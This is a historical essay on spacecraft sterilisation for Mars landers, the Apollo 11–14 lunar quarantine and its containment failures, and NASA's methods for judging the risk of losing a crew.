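The same lander would therefore need a day and a half of heating or none at all, depending on the chance that a microbe would grow on Mars, which nobody could measure. Under the 1964 limit, it would have needed about 47 hours whatever that chance was, because the limit applied to organisms aboard. The number of organisms was also uncertain, and Meltzer reports that estimates for a Viking-type lander ranged from 100,000 to 1 billion, which changed the heating time by more than 20 hours. Better sampling before launch could narrow that range, but it could not show whether a microbe would grow on Mars.

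### The dispute of 1967

Two papers in *Science* in early 1967 called for COSPAR to abandon its standards. Horowitz and two colleagues argued that microbes sealed inside a spacecraft would almost certainly stay there, and that any that escaped would almost certainly fail to grow. They thought it was enough to sterilise the surfaces, which would have spared engineers the trouble and expense of heating a whole spacecraft. Horowitz cared about the search for life, and later designed one of Viking's three life-detection experiments, but he thought the chance of microbes both escaping and growing was small enough to ignore.

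Sagan and colleagues replied that they would not treat a small compound risk as zero "when the stakes are very high". A microbe that divided only once a month, with nothing to limit it, could fill the Martian soil as densely as Earth's in less than a decade. They also questioned Horowitz's low estimates of the chances that microbes would escape a lander and that they would grow on Mars. A crash might shatter the lander, and windblown dust might wear it away. They argued that estimating growth on an average patch of Mars was a mistake, because scientists looking for life would deliberately send landers to the warmest and wettest places they could find.

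Their most general argument was that the burden of proof must fall on those who want to relax the standards. This rule is sensible when a mistake can't be undone, but it can also keep a precaution in place forever, since someone can always think of another way for a spacecraft to fall apart. They themselves appealed to erosion mechanisms that nobody had yet thought of. Their position is more reasonable because they named experiments that could change their minds, such as crashing spacecraft parts at various speeds and exposing dust-coated bacteria to ultraviolet light. They also conceded that less heat might be enough if it only had to reach the outer few millimetres.

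In the other paper, Bruce Murray and two colleagues argued that Soviet spacecraft might already have contaminated Mars and Venus, so strict American standards would achieve little. Sagan and colleagues pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with Horowitz's paper, because if contamination was nearly impossible, the Soviet probes had not caused any. They compared Mars to a dry forest, where a lighted match thrown in by one person may go out, but that does not make it safe for others to throw in more.

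The analogy holds as long as the first match may have gone out. If Mars were already contaminated, further precautions would protect much less, and the paper accepted that a real chance of this justified some reduction in effort. It argued that the reduction should be small, and that the United States would do better to give the Soviet Union batteries that could survive sterilisation than to let its own spacecraft carry microbes to Mars.

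### What was known of Soviet practice

Soviet scientists said that they sterilised their spacecraft but for years gave few details. In 1959 Sagan asked the Soviet microbiologist G. F. Gause how they had sterilised a probe that had hit the Moon. Gause replied that every manufacturer of canned food knew the methods, and compared the details to a drug company's trade secrets. The United States was not fully open either, because much of its expertise came from the Army's biological warfare laboratories, which could not share classified results.

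Western scientists could learn more from the flight paths of Soviet probes. A planetary probe usually had two parts, a capsule meant to land and an unsterilised carrier called the bus. Soviet controllers aimed both at the planet and planned to steer the bus away shortly before arrival, so if they lost contact, the bus would crash. Aiming both parts to miss and then steering only the capsule in is safer, but the capsule then needs its own engine. Soviet controllers lost contact with Venera 3 before it reached Venus in March 1966, and American scientists concluded that both bus and capsule had hit the planet. Zond 2 may have struck Mars in 1965. British radio tracking indicated that it was on a collision course, though a senior Soviet scientist said it would miss by 1,500 kilometres. By comparison, NASA initially aimed its Mariner 4 probe to miss Mars by at least 600,000 kilometres.

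In 1972 the Soviet scientist V. I. Vashkov told a COSPAR meeting that his colleagues treated lander parts with heat or radiation, assembled them in clean rooms and exposed the finished lander to sterilising gas for 6 hours at 50°C. NASA's planetary quarantine officer found his account consistent with published Soviet papers. According to Meltzer, the Soviets also built three identical spacecraft at a time and ground one up to count its microbes. If so, they were checking the insides of their spacecraft more directly than NASA could with swabs. But the military ran the launches, and the Soviet planetary protection team had no authority over them. No outsider checked the Soviet practices, and Article IX did not give anyone the right to do so.

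### How NASA cleaned and heated the Viking landers

NASA launched two Viking spacecraft in 1975, each with an orbiter and a lander, to look for life on Mars. It left the orbiters unsterilised and planned their paths so that they would not hit the planet. The landers had to meet the full standard.

Work began years earlier, when JPL tested more than 40,000 parts of 262 types to see which still worked after heating. Engineers chose nickel-cadmium batteries because lighter silver-zinc ones leaked after sterilisation, and they replaced solders and coatings that cracked or swelled. Suppliers and the main contractor, Martin Marietta, heated components before assembly to kill microbes sealed inside. Workers then put the landers together in clean rooms and swabbed the surfaces at each stage.

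The swab tests counted spores, the dormant form in which some bacteria survive heat and drying. Before the final heating, each lander carried on average no more than 300 spores per square metre of surface, and no more than 300,000 in total. Staff at the Kennedy Space Center then sealed each lander in an airtight cover, called a bioshield, and put it in a heating chamber. They also pumped hot nitrogen through the inside so that the outer parts would not overheat while the centre was still warming up.

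NASA required 30 hours at 111.7°C, counted from when the coldest contaminated point reached that temperature. The temperature was a compromise, because killing the same share of microbes takes about ten times as long at 104°C as at 125°C, but lower temperatures do less damage to electronics. Including warming and cooling, one lander spent over 43 hours in the chamber in June 1975, and parts of it reached 116°C. The other spent almost 50 hours. The National Academies credit the heating with a further 10,000-fold reduction, to about 30 spores on the surfaces of each lander. The figure of 30 is calculated, because opening the bioshield to count the survivors would have let new microbes in. The bioshields stayed closed until the spacecraft had left Earth's atmosphere.

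The makers of the instruments that would look for life heated them separately for 54 hours at 120°C, because microbes carried from Earth could be mistaken for Martian life. The heat limited which experiments were possible, since it would have broken down glucose, a food that most known organisms can use, and an enzyme needed for another proposed experiment. One lander's chemical analyser also developed a leak during the final heating. NASA did not repair it, because that would have meant opening the bioshield, repeating the whole process and perhaps missing the launch date. The leak spoiled only the most sensitive measurements.

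Engineers also found that parts tough enough to survive the sterilization oven were very reliable, and both Viking landers worked well on Mars for a long time. This weakens the complaint, common since Ranger, that heating spacecraft makes them fail, though Viking succeeded only because it was designed for heat from the start.

After landing, the biology instruments ran self-checks before taking in any soil and detected no contamination. This is good evidence that the instruments were clean, but weaker evidence that the rest of each lander was, because it had been heated less. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* put the chance of contamination at 6 in a million for each lander, far below NASA's limit. Like all such figures, this one included an estimate of the chance that microbes would grow on Mars.

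### Why categories replaced probabilities

The Viking landers found strong oxidising chemicals and no detectable organic compounds in the soil at both sites. A Space Science Board study in 1978 concluded that Earth's microbes could not grow within a few centimetres of the surface between the polar caps, and gave the very low figures mentioned above. The evidence on growth had shifted towards Horowitz's view, but the two landers had sampled only a few square metres between them and had dug no deeper than 6 centimetres.

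The study's numbers also revived doubts about the whole method. The National Academies call them subjective and note that estimates of the chance of growth had varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. An engineer could therefore meet or miss a limit of 1 in 1,000 depending on which expert's estimate was used. The calculation also required the number of future landings, which nobody knew.

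NASA proposed a replacement in 1982, and COSPAR adopted it in 1984. The new policy sorted missions by where they were going and what they would do there:

| Category | Mission | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life | None |
| II | Any mission to a body of interest, where contamination is very unlikely to spoil later research | Plans and reports |
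| III | Flybys and orbiters of worlds where contamination could spoil later research, such as Mars | Limits on accidental impact, clean-room assembly |
| IV | Landers and probes to those worlds | Microbe counts, cleaning, sometimes sterilisation |
| V | Missions that return to Earth | Separate rules for the return, covering samples from Mars among others |

Spore limits for Mars landers followed in the early 1990s and were based directly on Viking. A lander that is not looking for life may carry as many spores as Viking did before its final heating, 300 per square metre and 300,000 in total. One that is looking for life must match Viking's level after heating, about 30 in total. By then cost was also a consideration, because many of the newer, more delicate electronic parts could not withstand the heat.

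A spore limit is much easier to check than a probability. An inspector can swab a lander before launch to see whether it meets the limit, and two inspectors should get roughly the same answer. The standard test heats a sample to 80°C and counts what grows in a dish within three days, but laboratory cultures of this kind can miss as many as 99% of the microbes in a population.

The guess about growth also remained. The National Academies observe that any fixed spore limit implies a value for it. In the example above, a lander with 300,000 organisms and no final heating stays within its share only if the chance of growth is below about 1 in 18 million. Someone who thinks the true figure is 1 in 1,000 should find the modern limit far too loose, but nothing in the rule would lead them to consider the chance of growth. COSPAR had to consider it explicitly again in 2002, when it added stricter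 limits for "special regions" of Mars, such as places where liquid water may occur. Any lander going to one must be as clean as Viking was after heating, even if it is not looking for life. To decide which regions are special, scientists have to judge where Earth's microbes could grow.

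## The Apollo quarantine and its failures, 1963 to 1971

NASA could protect Mars by sterilizing its landers with heat, but this method could not be used on astronauts returning from the Moon. NASA therefore had to rely on containment to prevent back contamination, and that containment had to hold from the lunar surface, through splashdown in the Pacific Ocean, to a laboratory in Houston.

### How lunar microbes became a condition of the landing

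The Space Science Board warned NASA about lunar microbes in 1960 and again in June 1962, when it wrote that alien organisms could cause "a disaster of enormous significance to mankind". Carl Sagan gave a similar warning that year about the Apollo crews. NASA took no action. Meltzer suggests that the new agency had more urgent problems and that biologists had little influence in it. In April 1963 Senator Margaret Chase Smith of Maine raised the danger at a budget hearing. Officials promised to study it and then let the matter drop. (A secret presidential memorandum of the same month required advance review of some large-scale experiments, but there is no known record that NASA applied it to the landing.)

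NASA cared much more about protecting the Moon rocks than about quarantine. In February 1964 Elbert King and Donald Flory, geoscientists at the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, drew up plans for a laboratory where staff could open the sample boxes without spoiling the contents. With changes, a building that kept Earth's air away from the rocks could also keep anything in the rocks away from people, so those who wanted a quarantine could add it to a laboratory geologists already wanted.

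The Space Science Board held its conference on back contamination in Washington on 29 and 30 July 1964. Biologists, doctors, Army laboratory staff and officials from several agencies attended. They reasoned partly from past epidemics among people with no immunity. They also considered a possibility with no human precedent, that an organism that barely survived on the Moon might multiply so fast in Earth's milder conditions that it crowded out existing life. They thought life on the Moon extremely unlikely, but supported quarantine "no matter how slight the possibility of life might appear to be".

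They believed that people would probably fail to contain a microscopic threat and could at best slow its release until scientists found a countermeasure, according to Deccan Herald's *Cosmic Luck*, which reprints a New York Times report on Degroot's research. They recommended isolating the astronauts for at least three weeks, and some wanted four or five. Three weeks is long enough for influenza or measles to appear. But rabies can take months and leprosy years, and nobody knew which of these a lunar disease would resemble.

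The conference had no power over NASA, but the Public Health Service did. Its head, the Surgeon General, had legal authority to keep infectious diseases out of the United States. At a meeting on 27 September 1965, King argued that ultraviolet light, heat and lack of water had probably sterilised the Moon's surface, so NASA could treat surface samples less strictly than those from below. James Goddard, chief of the service's Communicable Disease Center (CDC), replied that microbes might survive in sheltered spots, and nobody present could prove otherwise. He wanted strict quarantine "even if it cost $50 million". The Gemini astronauts, who had only orbited Earth, had worn no protective suits when they boarded their recovery ship. The service also said at the meeting that it would refuse to let the Apollo crews into the country if NASA handled them the same way.

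King was right about the surface, as far as anyone has found. Goddard prevailed because he could block the crew's return and NASA had no data to counter him. Soon afterwards Owen Maynard, who ran systems engineering in Houston, told his staff that they were "morally obligated to prevent any possible contamination of the Earth", and that limits on weight, cost or schedule were no excuse.

NASA then had to persuade Congress to pay for the building. It asked for $9.1 million for construction, excluding equipment. At a House subcommittee hearing on 1 March 1966, James Fulton of Pennsylvania and Donald Rumsfeld of Illinois asked why NASA could not use existing laboratories, and why Houston should get another expensive facility. The subcommittee removed the money. NASA hurriedly surveyed 27 existing facilities and examined eight closely. None could do the job without new construction, which would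 cost an estimated $9 million to $11.8 million. Fulton objected that seven of the survey team's nine members worked for NASA.

Fulton also questioned the hazard itself, since meteoroids that might carry the ingredients of life had always struck the Earth. George Mueller answered that the heat of entry would have destroyed any organisms. This answer was weak because the inside of a large meteorite can stay cool. But most of the argument concerned cost and location, and the schedule helped Mueller, because the laboratory would delay the landing beyond 1969 if construction did not start soon. In May the House passed NASA's authorisation bill, including the laboratory, by 349 votes to 10. By late August both houses had agreed on $8.1 million for the laboratory, about 0.16% of NASA's budget for the year.

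### A committee without the power to stop a flight

In January 1966 NASA began setting up the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, which the Surgeon General had proposed. David Sencer, Goddard's successor at the CDC, chaired it. The Departments of Agriculture and the Interior had seats because a lunar organism might harm crops, livestock or wildlife, and the microbiologist Wolf Vishniac represented the National Academy of Sciences. Counting alternates, nine of the 17 people on Meltzer's membership list represented NASA and its centres, although one of them was the Public Health Service's liaison officer in Houston.

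The committee first advised on policy but came to approve the detailed procedures, including the rules for releasing people and rocks from quarantine. It was also supposed to certify the laboratory before the landing. Some outside agencies wanted final approval over every part of the mission that might affect containment. NASA did not want any single agency to be able to halt Apollo, and the two sides negotiated for more than 18 months.

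Under an agreement of 24 August 1967, the outside agencies promised to take no action that might affect the lunar programme, such as keeping astronauts out of the country, unless every agency on the committee recommended it. NASA was one of those agencies, so it could veto any such action. In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might weaken containment, except where the safety of the mission required it, but it could describe almost any change as a safety measure. The Academy's resolution of 1960 had left open whether outsiders on a joint committee could stop a flight. After the 1967 agreement, they could delay or embarrass NASA by withholding a certificate, but the Public Health Service could no longer use its strongest threat, barring astronauts from the country, without NASA's consent.

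The government had much clearer power over individuals than anyone outside NASA had over NASA itself. On 2 July 1969 the regulatory agencies authorised Charles Berry, the chief doctor in Houston, to impose a quarantine at any stage of Apollo 11. A NASA regulation dated 16 July, the day of the launch, let the agency's administrator quarantine any person, animal or object that had touched another celestial body, or had been exposed to something that had. Anyone who broke the rules risked a fine of up to $5,000 or a year in prison.

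### The laboratory and its two disputes

Builders finished the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in September 1967. One part housed astronauts and anyone else exposed to lunar material, and another held the samples. Each had its own barrier, with sealed walls, filtered air and sterilised waste. Technicians handled the rocks through gloves built into closed cabinets, and passed tools in and out through autoclaves, which sterilise objects with pressurised steam. Fort Detrick, the Army's biological warfare centre, had similar equipment, but it only had to keep germs in, while the laboratory also had to keep contamination out of the samples.

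In Houston, containing germs and keeping the rocks clean required opposite air pressures. Geologists and chemists wanted higher pressure around the rocks, so that any leak would blow outwards and carry contamination away. Biologists wanted lower pressure, so that any leak would draw air inwards and keep microbes from escaping. The biologists won, which infuriated the geologists.

The geologists had good reason to worry. The main chamber for opening sample boxes held a vacuum to imitate the Moon, so the air outside pressed on its gloves at about 15 pounds per square inch. On 31 July 1969 one of the gloves burst. Air rushed in and exposed most of the samples in the system to the laboratory's atmosphere. The biologists would have wanted air to flow inward, since that made an escape less likely, but two technicians were still exposed to the rocks and had to go into quarantine. Staff then stopped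 using a vacuum for most samples and filled the chamber with dry nitrogen, which put far less strain on the gloves.

The other dispute was over which microbe the building had to be able to contain. The interagency committee designed its safeguards around *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague, because it was the deadliest the committee could find. But the bacterium is adapted to fleas and rats, and it forms no spores that could survive on the Moon. John Hodge, who led an inspection of the laboratory in late 1968, suggested a trial with *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever. It kills far fewer people, but it spreads through the air, survives harsh conditions in a spore-like form, and can infect someone who inhales fewer than ten bacteria.

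Hodge's choice was better for testing containment. How hard a germ is to contain depends on how easily it gets through barriers, how long it lives outside and how few germs are enough to start an infection, not on how deadly it is. NASA's managers objected to releasing a live pathogen in their own building, and the committee also advised against it, because a leak could have sickened thousands of people just before the landing. The objection was reasonable, but it implied that they did not trust the building to hold Q fever. The 1964 conference had recommended practising with harmless microbes, which can reveal a leak without making anyone ill, although they can't show how a hardier organism would behave.

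### Testing the rocks on living things

The tests followed a protocol that a team at Baylor University College of Medicine published in June 1967. Doctors compared the microbes on each astronaut before and after the flight. Laboratory staff tried to grow organisms from the lunar material in dishes of nutrients. They also fed or applied ground-up rock to animals, including germ-free mice, Japanese quail, cockroaches, houseflies, shrimp, oysters and minnows, and to 33 kinds of economically important plants. If nothing grew and nothing fell ill, the committee would recommend releasing the samples. If an organism appeared, staff would try to find out whether it came from Earth and whether it caused harm.

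In February 1967 the interagency committee had narrowed the search to infectious microbes rather than any form of life. This made the work possible, but it didn't fully cover the second danger the 1964 conference had described. A reader commenting on *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a photosynthetic microbe that poisons nothing but grows slightly better than Earth's own plankton. Every shrimp in the test tank would survive, and the first sign of the microbe might be a slowly spreading patch of colour in the sea. Growing cultures might have revealed it, but only if it could grow on one of the nutrients provided.

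Biologists and geologists also argued over how much lunar rock the quarantine tests should use up. Scientists outside NASA wanted to cap the tests at 5% of the material, while Berry asked for 10%. In June 1967 Walter Kemmerer, a doctor at the Houston centre, calculated that the tests needed about 1.2 kilograms to be 99.9% reliable, however much rock the astronauts brought back. His result depended on an assumed number of microbes per gram.

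A simplified calculation shows why that assumption matters. If microbes are scattered at random and a sample contains *n* of them on average, the chance that it contains none is e⁻ⁿ. That chance falls to about 1 in 1,000 when *n* is 7. A 1.2-kilogram sample will contain at least that many on average if there is at least one microbe per 170 grams or so. But if there is only one per kilogram, the same sample has a 30% chance of containing none, and a 100-gram sample has a 90% chance. For Apollo 11, staff set aside 100 grams of the cleanest material and a few hundred grams of other fragments. Finding no microbes in these was good evidence against abundant life in the places sampled, but much weaker evidence against rare life. The calculation also assumes that the tests detect every microbe present.

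### The capsule in the ocean

The interagency committee originally planned to keep the barrier closed throughout the return. A crane would lift the unopened capsule, with the crew inside, onto an aircraft carrier. Sailors would seal it in a large van, which would later dock with an airlock in the laboratory wall.

NASA decided that keeping the astronauts sealed in the capsule while a crane lifted it onto the carrier might kill them. A capsule floating in tropical water would become dangerously hot unless it drew in outside air. The carrier's crane could safely lift 32,000 pounds, but engineers estimated that a capsule in 8-foot swells might put a load of 44,000 pounds on it. A swinging capsule could also smash into the ship's side. NASA therefore planned to ventilate the capsule, let the men climb out at sea and take them to the ship by helicopter.

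The committee asked for a bacterial filter on the vents. NASA found that a filter catching 99.9% of bacteria would cut the airflow by about 83%. Restoring the cooling would have required replacing a 15-watt fan with a 325-watt one and adding about 470 pounds. In October 1966 the committee agreed to do without the filter if the cabin air circulated continuously through canisters of lithium hydroxide. The canisters were already on board to absorb carbon dioxide, and they also trapped dust.

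The case for the canisters rested on a calculation of how much dust they would remove from the cabin air. Each pass through them removed at least 43% of the particles, and the air made 180 passes a day. Less than 1% of the particles would remain after 10 passes, and there would be over 470 passes in the 63 hours before splashdown. Modelling in Houston predicted that 10⁻⁹⁰% of the original particles would be left, which is effectively none. But the calculation covered only floating dust, and its result did not allow for the possibility that dust would cling to surfaces. Past flights suggested that dust would float in weightlessness, but on Apollo 11 it clung to every surface it touched, and the crew's improvised vacuum cleaner worked poorly. The Apollo 12 capsule returned with dust on every surface and still in the air.

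The committee changed its mind in February 1968 and asked again for a filter. Vishniac proposed that divers fit one over the vents from outside after splashdown, with its own power pack and fans to keep the crew cool. NASA's engineers rejected the idea as dangerous for the divers in open water. Vishniac called it "irresponsible to leave a large breach in the biological barrier" and complained to the president of the National Academy of Sciences that NASA was using Apollo's momentum to "brush aside the inconvenient restraints" that the committee thought essential. In April 1969 Sencer wrote that opening the capsule at sea violated the principle of containment, but he accepted it, provided the crew followed strict cleaning procedures.

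NASA did add some protection. On 24 July 1969 a diver opened the hatch, threw in three isolation suits with filters, and closed it again. The astronauts put on the suits before climbing out. They and the recovery crew then scrubbed one another with bleach, and divers wiped the vents and hatch with iodine. A helicopter took the astronauts to the carrier, where they entered a sealed trailer kept at a lower air pressure than outside. When they took off the suits there, they found salt water inside, so the suits had probably leaked.

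None of this could recover air that had already left the capsule. IFLScience's *After Returning From the Moon, the Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined* points out that the capsule had also vented on the way down. John Rummel, who twice served as NASA's planetary protection officer, told the New York Times that "we would have been toast" if the capsule had carried organisms able to reproduce in the ocean. NASA had therefore planned the most serious gap in the quarantine, and had done so after its own reviewers objected.

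### Rehearsals and certification

The laboratory was meant to be the strongest part of the system, but it was far from ready when Hodge's team inspected it in November and December 1968, seven months before the landing. According to Degroot, the team identified 140 deficiencies. Meltzer counts 72 changes that the inspectors considered mandatory and 91 that they considered desirable.

The rehearsals went badly too. In February 1969 a filter released simulated contaminants into the car park. During a month-long simulation that began in March, every laboratory in the building suffered a containment failure and every mouse died. Vishniac reported that the autoclaves, the main way of sterilising objects leaving the barrier, tended to fill with water. On 7 April Sencer wrote to Thomas Paine, NASA's administrator, that he would not certify the laboratory without "rather drastic changes". He thought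 staff saw quarantine as "an imposed operation to be done the easiest way possible". The Public Health Service was already planning to use other facilities if the laboratory failed.

This threat had some effect. Paine replied in May that staff had corrected the faults in the autoclaves, and a team led by the service's liaison officer inspected the building at the end of the month. But the committee did not check whether NASA had made the changes the team asked for. The director of each test area signed a certificate that the area was ready, and NASA sent the certificates to the committee for its agreement. The last signature came less than 24 hours before the capsule landed in the Pacific, when refusing to certify the laboratory could no longer stop the mission.

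The plan also allowed an exception to the quarantine, which no inspection would have removed. If someone inside became too ill for the doctors there to treat, NASA would rush the patient to an ordinary hospital. Sagan and the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal noticed that a severe lunar infection might cause such an emergency. The quarantine would then have released the patient most likely to start an epidemic while holding astronauts who were healthy or mildly ill. Surgeons and dentists had agreed to enter the quarantine if necessary, which made a hospital transfer less likely, but it remained the last resort.

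### The breaches of July and August 1969

The film and rocks reached Houston before the crew did. A photographic technician, Terry Slezak, picked up a film cassette and found his hand covered in black dust. Neil Armstrong had dropped the magazine on the Moon. Slezak and five colleagues scrubbed themselves with bleach, showered and went into quarantine. Degroot found many more failures in NASA's archives, and reports from the laboratory make it possible to date them:

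| Date in 1969 | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| 27 July | A bag of lunar samples leaked, and a drain overflowed in the room prepared for the capsule |
| 28 July | A glove tore on a cabinet holding quail |
| 29 and 30 July | Gas bubbled up through a bathroom fixture, then through urinals and drinking fountains |
| 31 July | The glove burst on the vacuum chamber, exposing two technicians |
| 2 August | An instrument punctured another cabinet glove |
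| 3 August | The pressure difference in the vacuum chamber suddenly vanished |
| 5 August | Sewer lines bubbled in a lavatory, and doctors put three men under daily observation |
| 6 August | A leaking autoclave line sprayed four people with contaminated liquid |

Deccan Herald reports that 24 workers were exposed to lunar material in the weeks after the crew's return. In a study quoted by Fast Company Middle East, Degroot concluded that the breaches "would likely have exposed the terrestrial biosphere to contamination" if lunar microbes had existed.

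Gas rising through the drains was a more worrying failure than a torn glove, because plumbing can carry material around a barrier without anyone noticing. A torn glove exposes the wearer, but the outer barrier still works if that person then goes into quarantine. Meltzer, who also used the laboratory's daily reports, writes that staff corrected a sewage fault on 28 July before it broke containment. The records are clearer evidence of frequent failures inside the building than of anything getting out. But staff could report only the exposures they noticed. Slezak noticed his because the dust was black, and staff would not have recorded an invisible organism that passed through a small hole in a glove.

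### What the public was told

Most newspapers ignored the quarantine until 1968. That year an influenza pandemic reached the United States, where it killed around 100,000 people. In 1969 Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain* described an extraterrestrial germ in a laboratory modelled on the one in Houston. Thousands of people wrote to NASA about Moon germs. Officials had another reason to isolate the astronauts before launch. If one came home with ordinary influenza, NASA might struggle to convince anyone that it had not come from the Moon.

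In June 1969 John Pickering, who directed lunar receiving operations, told reporters that the arrangements went well beyond the state of the art. This was true in the sense that no comparable building existed. But Pickering was also secretary of the interagency committee, whose chairman had written two months earlier that the recovery plan violated containment. Some committee members took their objections to the press, which published critical articles, and the recovery was televised. An attentive person could therefore have known that the capsule was opened at sea, while NASA kept saying it was taking every precaution.

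NASA disclosed much less about the laboratory. It waited ten hours before telling the press about Slezak. By 6 August, 19 people were in quarantine, including the crew and support staff, and NASA kept most of them out of public view. The historian Jordan Bimm, quoted in the Deccan Herald article, calls the effort "planetary protection security theatre". The phrase fits NASA's public statements better than the laboratory, where people worked 60- or 70-hour weeks on equipment that would have had little purpose if the quarantine had been only for show. But the public still could not judge the risk that officials had accepted on its behalf, because the officials did not disclose how often the barriers failed.

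### Whether NASA made a reasonable trade

Meltzer's account of the recovery supports Degroot's view that NASA put smaller but more likely dangers ahead of an unlikely global one. When officials had to choose between risking injury to the astronauts and risking contamination of the Earth, they consistently protected the astronauts.

A rough calculation suggests how small the risk from lunar microbes would have had to be to justify opening the hatch at sea. Suppose that lifting the closed capsule had a 1-in-100 chance of killing all three men, or 0.03 expected deaths, and would have removed only a tenth of the danger from microbes because the laboratory leaked as well. With 3.5 billion people alive, opening the hatch at sea was then better only if the chance of bringing back an organism that would kill everyone was below about 1 in 12 billion. The lowest figure Mueller gave Congress for deadly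 material was 1 in a billion. If such material would have killed everyone, opening the hatch added 0.35 expected deaths to avoid 0.03. These inputs are invented, like most of the numbers in this case, but NASA would have needed a very confident estimate to justify its choice this way, and it did not have one.

John Stonesifer, who was in charge of recovery systems, thought NASA put the crew first because it did not believe back contamination would happen, with or without precautions. Lederberg had predicted this kind of lapse. Most space scientists thought the Moon was probably dead, and they had good physical reasons. If the risk really was negligible, NASA was right not to endanger three men for the sake of a procedure.

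This defence contradicts what NASA told Congress when it asked for the laboratory, which was that quarantine was essential and that it would take all precautions. Officials should not have called the precautions necessary if they thought the danger negligible, or opened the capsule if they thought it serious. They also had alternatives to choosing between the crew and the planet. Engineers could have tried harder to make an external filter like Vishniac's safe for divers, or NASA could have delayed the flight until it had a crane fit for the job. Either option would have put Kennedy's deadline of 1970 at greater risk than anyone's life.

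*Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* examines how a completely abstract argument about alien germs came to command money and effort. In 1959 only a few specialists worried about back contamination, but by 1966 NASA could not fly the mission without a plan for it. No illness or accident had prompted the change. This is remarkable compared with the response to Wiener's and Good's warnings about machines. The effort also had practical results, because the laboratory trained staff, found faults in its own equipment and isolated people whose exposure it detected.

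The two judgements are compatible because they concern different stages. Those who feared lunar microbes were very successful while NASA needed something from them, such as a justification for the laboratory or permission to bring the crew home. They lost most of the arguments after August 1967, when the agencies had given up the right to act alone and the launch date was approaching. The case is encouraging evidence that institutions can take a speculative risk seriously, but only up to the point where a precaution threatened the schedule or the crew. Degroot is right that the quarantine would probably have failed against a hardy organism. The main cause was a planned opening in the containment, which better gloves and autoclaves would not have fixed.

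### The end of quarantine

NASA relaxed the rules after Apollo 11. The isolation suits had made the astronauts dangerously hot, so in November 1969 the Apollo 12 crew wore clean flight suits and filter masks. Another cut glove sent 11 people into quarantine. The committee again asked for a filter on the capsule's vents, and NASA refused.

The Apollo 12 astronauts also brought back a camera from Surveyor 3, a robotic probe that had been on the Moon since 1967. Scientists in Houston grew a bacterium common in the human throat from a sample taken inside the camera. They concluded that someone had breathed on the camera before launch and that the microbe had survived more than two years on the Moon. Glavin, Dworkin and colleagues (2010) discuss the alternative suggestion that the camera picked up the bacterium in the receiving laboratory. Leaky barriers can cause a laboratory to raise false alarms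 as well as miss real hazards, and officials at the September 1965 meeting had predicted that apparent discoveries of life would probably turn out to be Earth microbes.

Early in 1970 the interagency committee decided to recommend an end to crew quarantine, because two missions had found no life and a very hostile environment. The Space Science Board disagreed because Apollo 13 was going to a highland site, where the crew would collect material thrown up from deep inside the Moon, and results from the flat plains might not apply. The board was right to object to generalising from a few samples. One scientist had remarked that his own work covered an area the size of three postage stamps and a thimbleful of material. Apollo 13 never landed on the Moon, so NASA kept the quarantine for Apollo 14, which went to the same site in early 1971.

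By Apollo 14, NASA was enforcing the quarantine less strictly. To get the crew home sooner, it moved them by helicopter from a sealed trailer on the ship to another on an aircraft. Berry protested that opening the first trailer would expose the whole ship, and that the procedures "clearly violate any pretext of maintaining an effective biological barrier". NASA went ahead. Tests on the new samples again found no organisms and no harm to any test species. On 26 April 1971 George Low, the acting administrator, ended the quarantine for later Moon flights, largely on the committee's advice. NASA kept its regulation on extraterrestrial exposure until 1991.

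## How NASA judged the risk of losing a crew, 1961 to 2011

During the Apollo quarantine, NASA put its astronauts' safety ahead of containing lunar microbes that might not exist. The astronauts had faced a real danger since May 1961, when Alan Shepard became the first American in space. Rocket failures, unlike lunar microbes, leave evidence that engineers can study, but NASA's managers still came to underestimate the risk of losing a Space Shuttle by a factor of at least a thousand.

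### Lists of failures and estimates of probability

NASA relied mostly on failure mode and effects analysis, a qualitative method in which engineers list how each part of a vehicle could fail and rate the worst result. On the shuttle, they rated a part Criticality 1 if its failure alone could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and Criticality 1R, for "redundant", if it had a backup. Dangerous parts that they could not design out went on a Critical Items List. According to the National Academies in 1988, each item needed a written reason for keeping it and a waiver of NASA's policy against flying with it.

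In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts work out which combinations of failures could destroy the vehicle, estimate the chance of each failure from tests, flight records or expert opinion, and combine these estimates to calculate the chance of an accident. In *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) point out that the method is most useful when a vehicle has flown only a few times, because engineers usually know more about its components than about the whole vehicle.

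The two methods can rank the same parts in opposite orders. Suppose a valve with no backup fails once in 100,000 flights, while two pumps back each other up and each fails once in 50. The valve is rated Criticality 1 and the pumps only 1R. But if the pumps fail independently, both will fail together once in 2,500 flights, which makes them 40 times as dangerous as the valve. If half of all pump failures have a cause that stops both, such as cold weather, both will fail about once in 100 flights. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that later shuttle studies traced up to 30% of the risk to parts rated below Criticality 1.

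Probabilistic assessment covers only the failures that somebody has thought of, and analysts have to use opinions where data are missing.

### Why NASA gave up the numbers during Apollo

NASA tried to calculate Apollo's chance of success. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a paper by the NASA engineer Jones, reports that the answer was "less than 5 percent". The administrator felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. The details are uncertain, and NASA's guide to probabilistic assessment introduces a similar story with the words "Legend has it".

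Paté-Cornell and Dillon attribute the gloomy results to the analysts' caution. To allow for uncertainty, the analysts used a pessimistic failure rate for each subsystem, and the effect compounded when the rates were combined. If a mission needs 300 parts to work and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the mission has a 74% chance of success. If the analysts instead assume a 1-in-100 chance for every part, the estimated chance of success falls to 5%.

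The Apollo estimate was wrong. Six of the seven attempts to land on the Moon succeeded, and no crew died in space. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the odds against at least six successes would have been about 10 million to one. NASA largely abandoned the method rather than correct the inputs. According to Jones, the head of Apollo reliability and safety decided that "Statistics don't count for anything".

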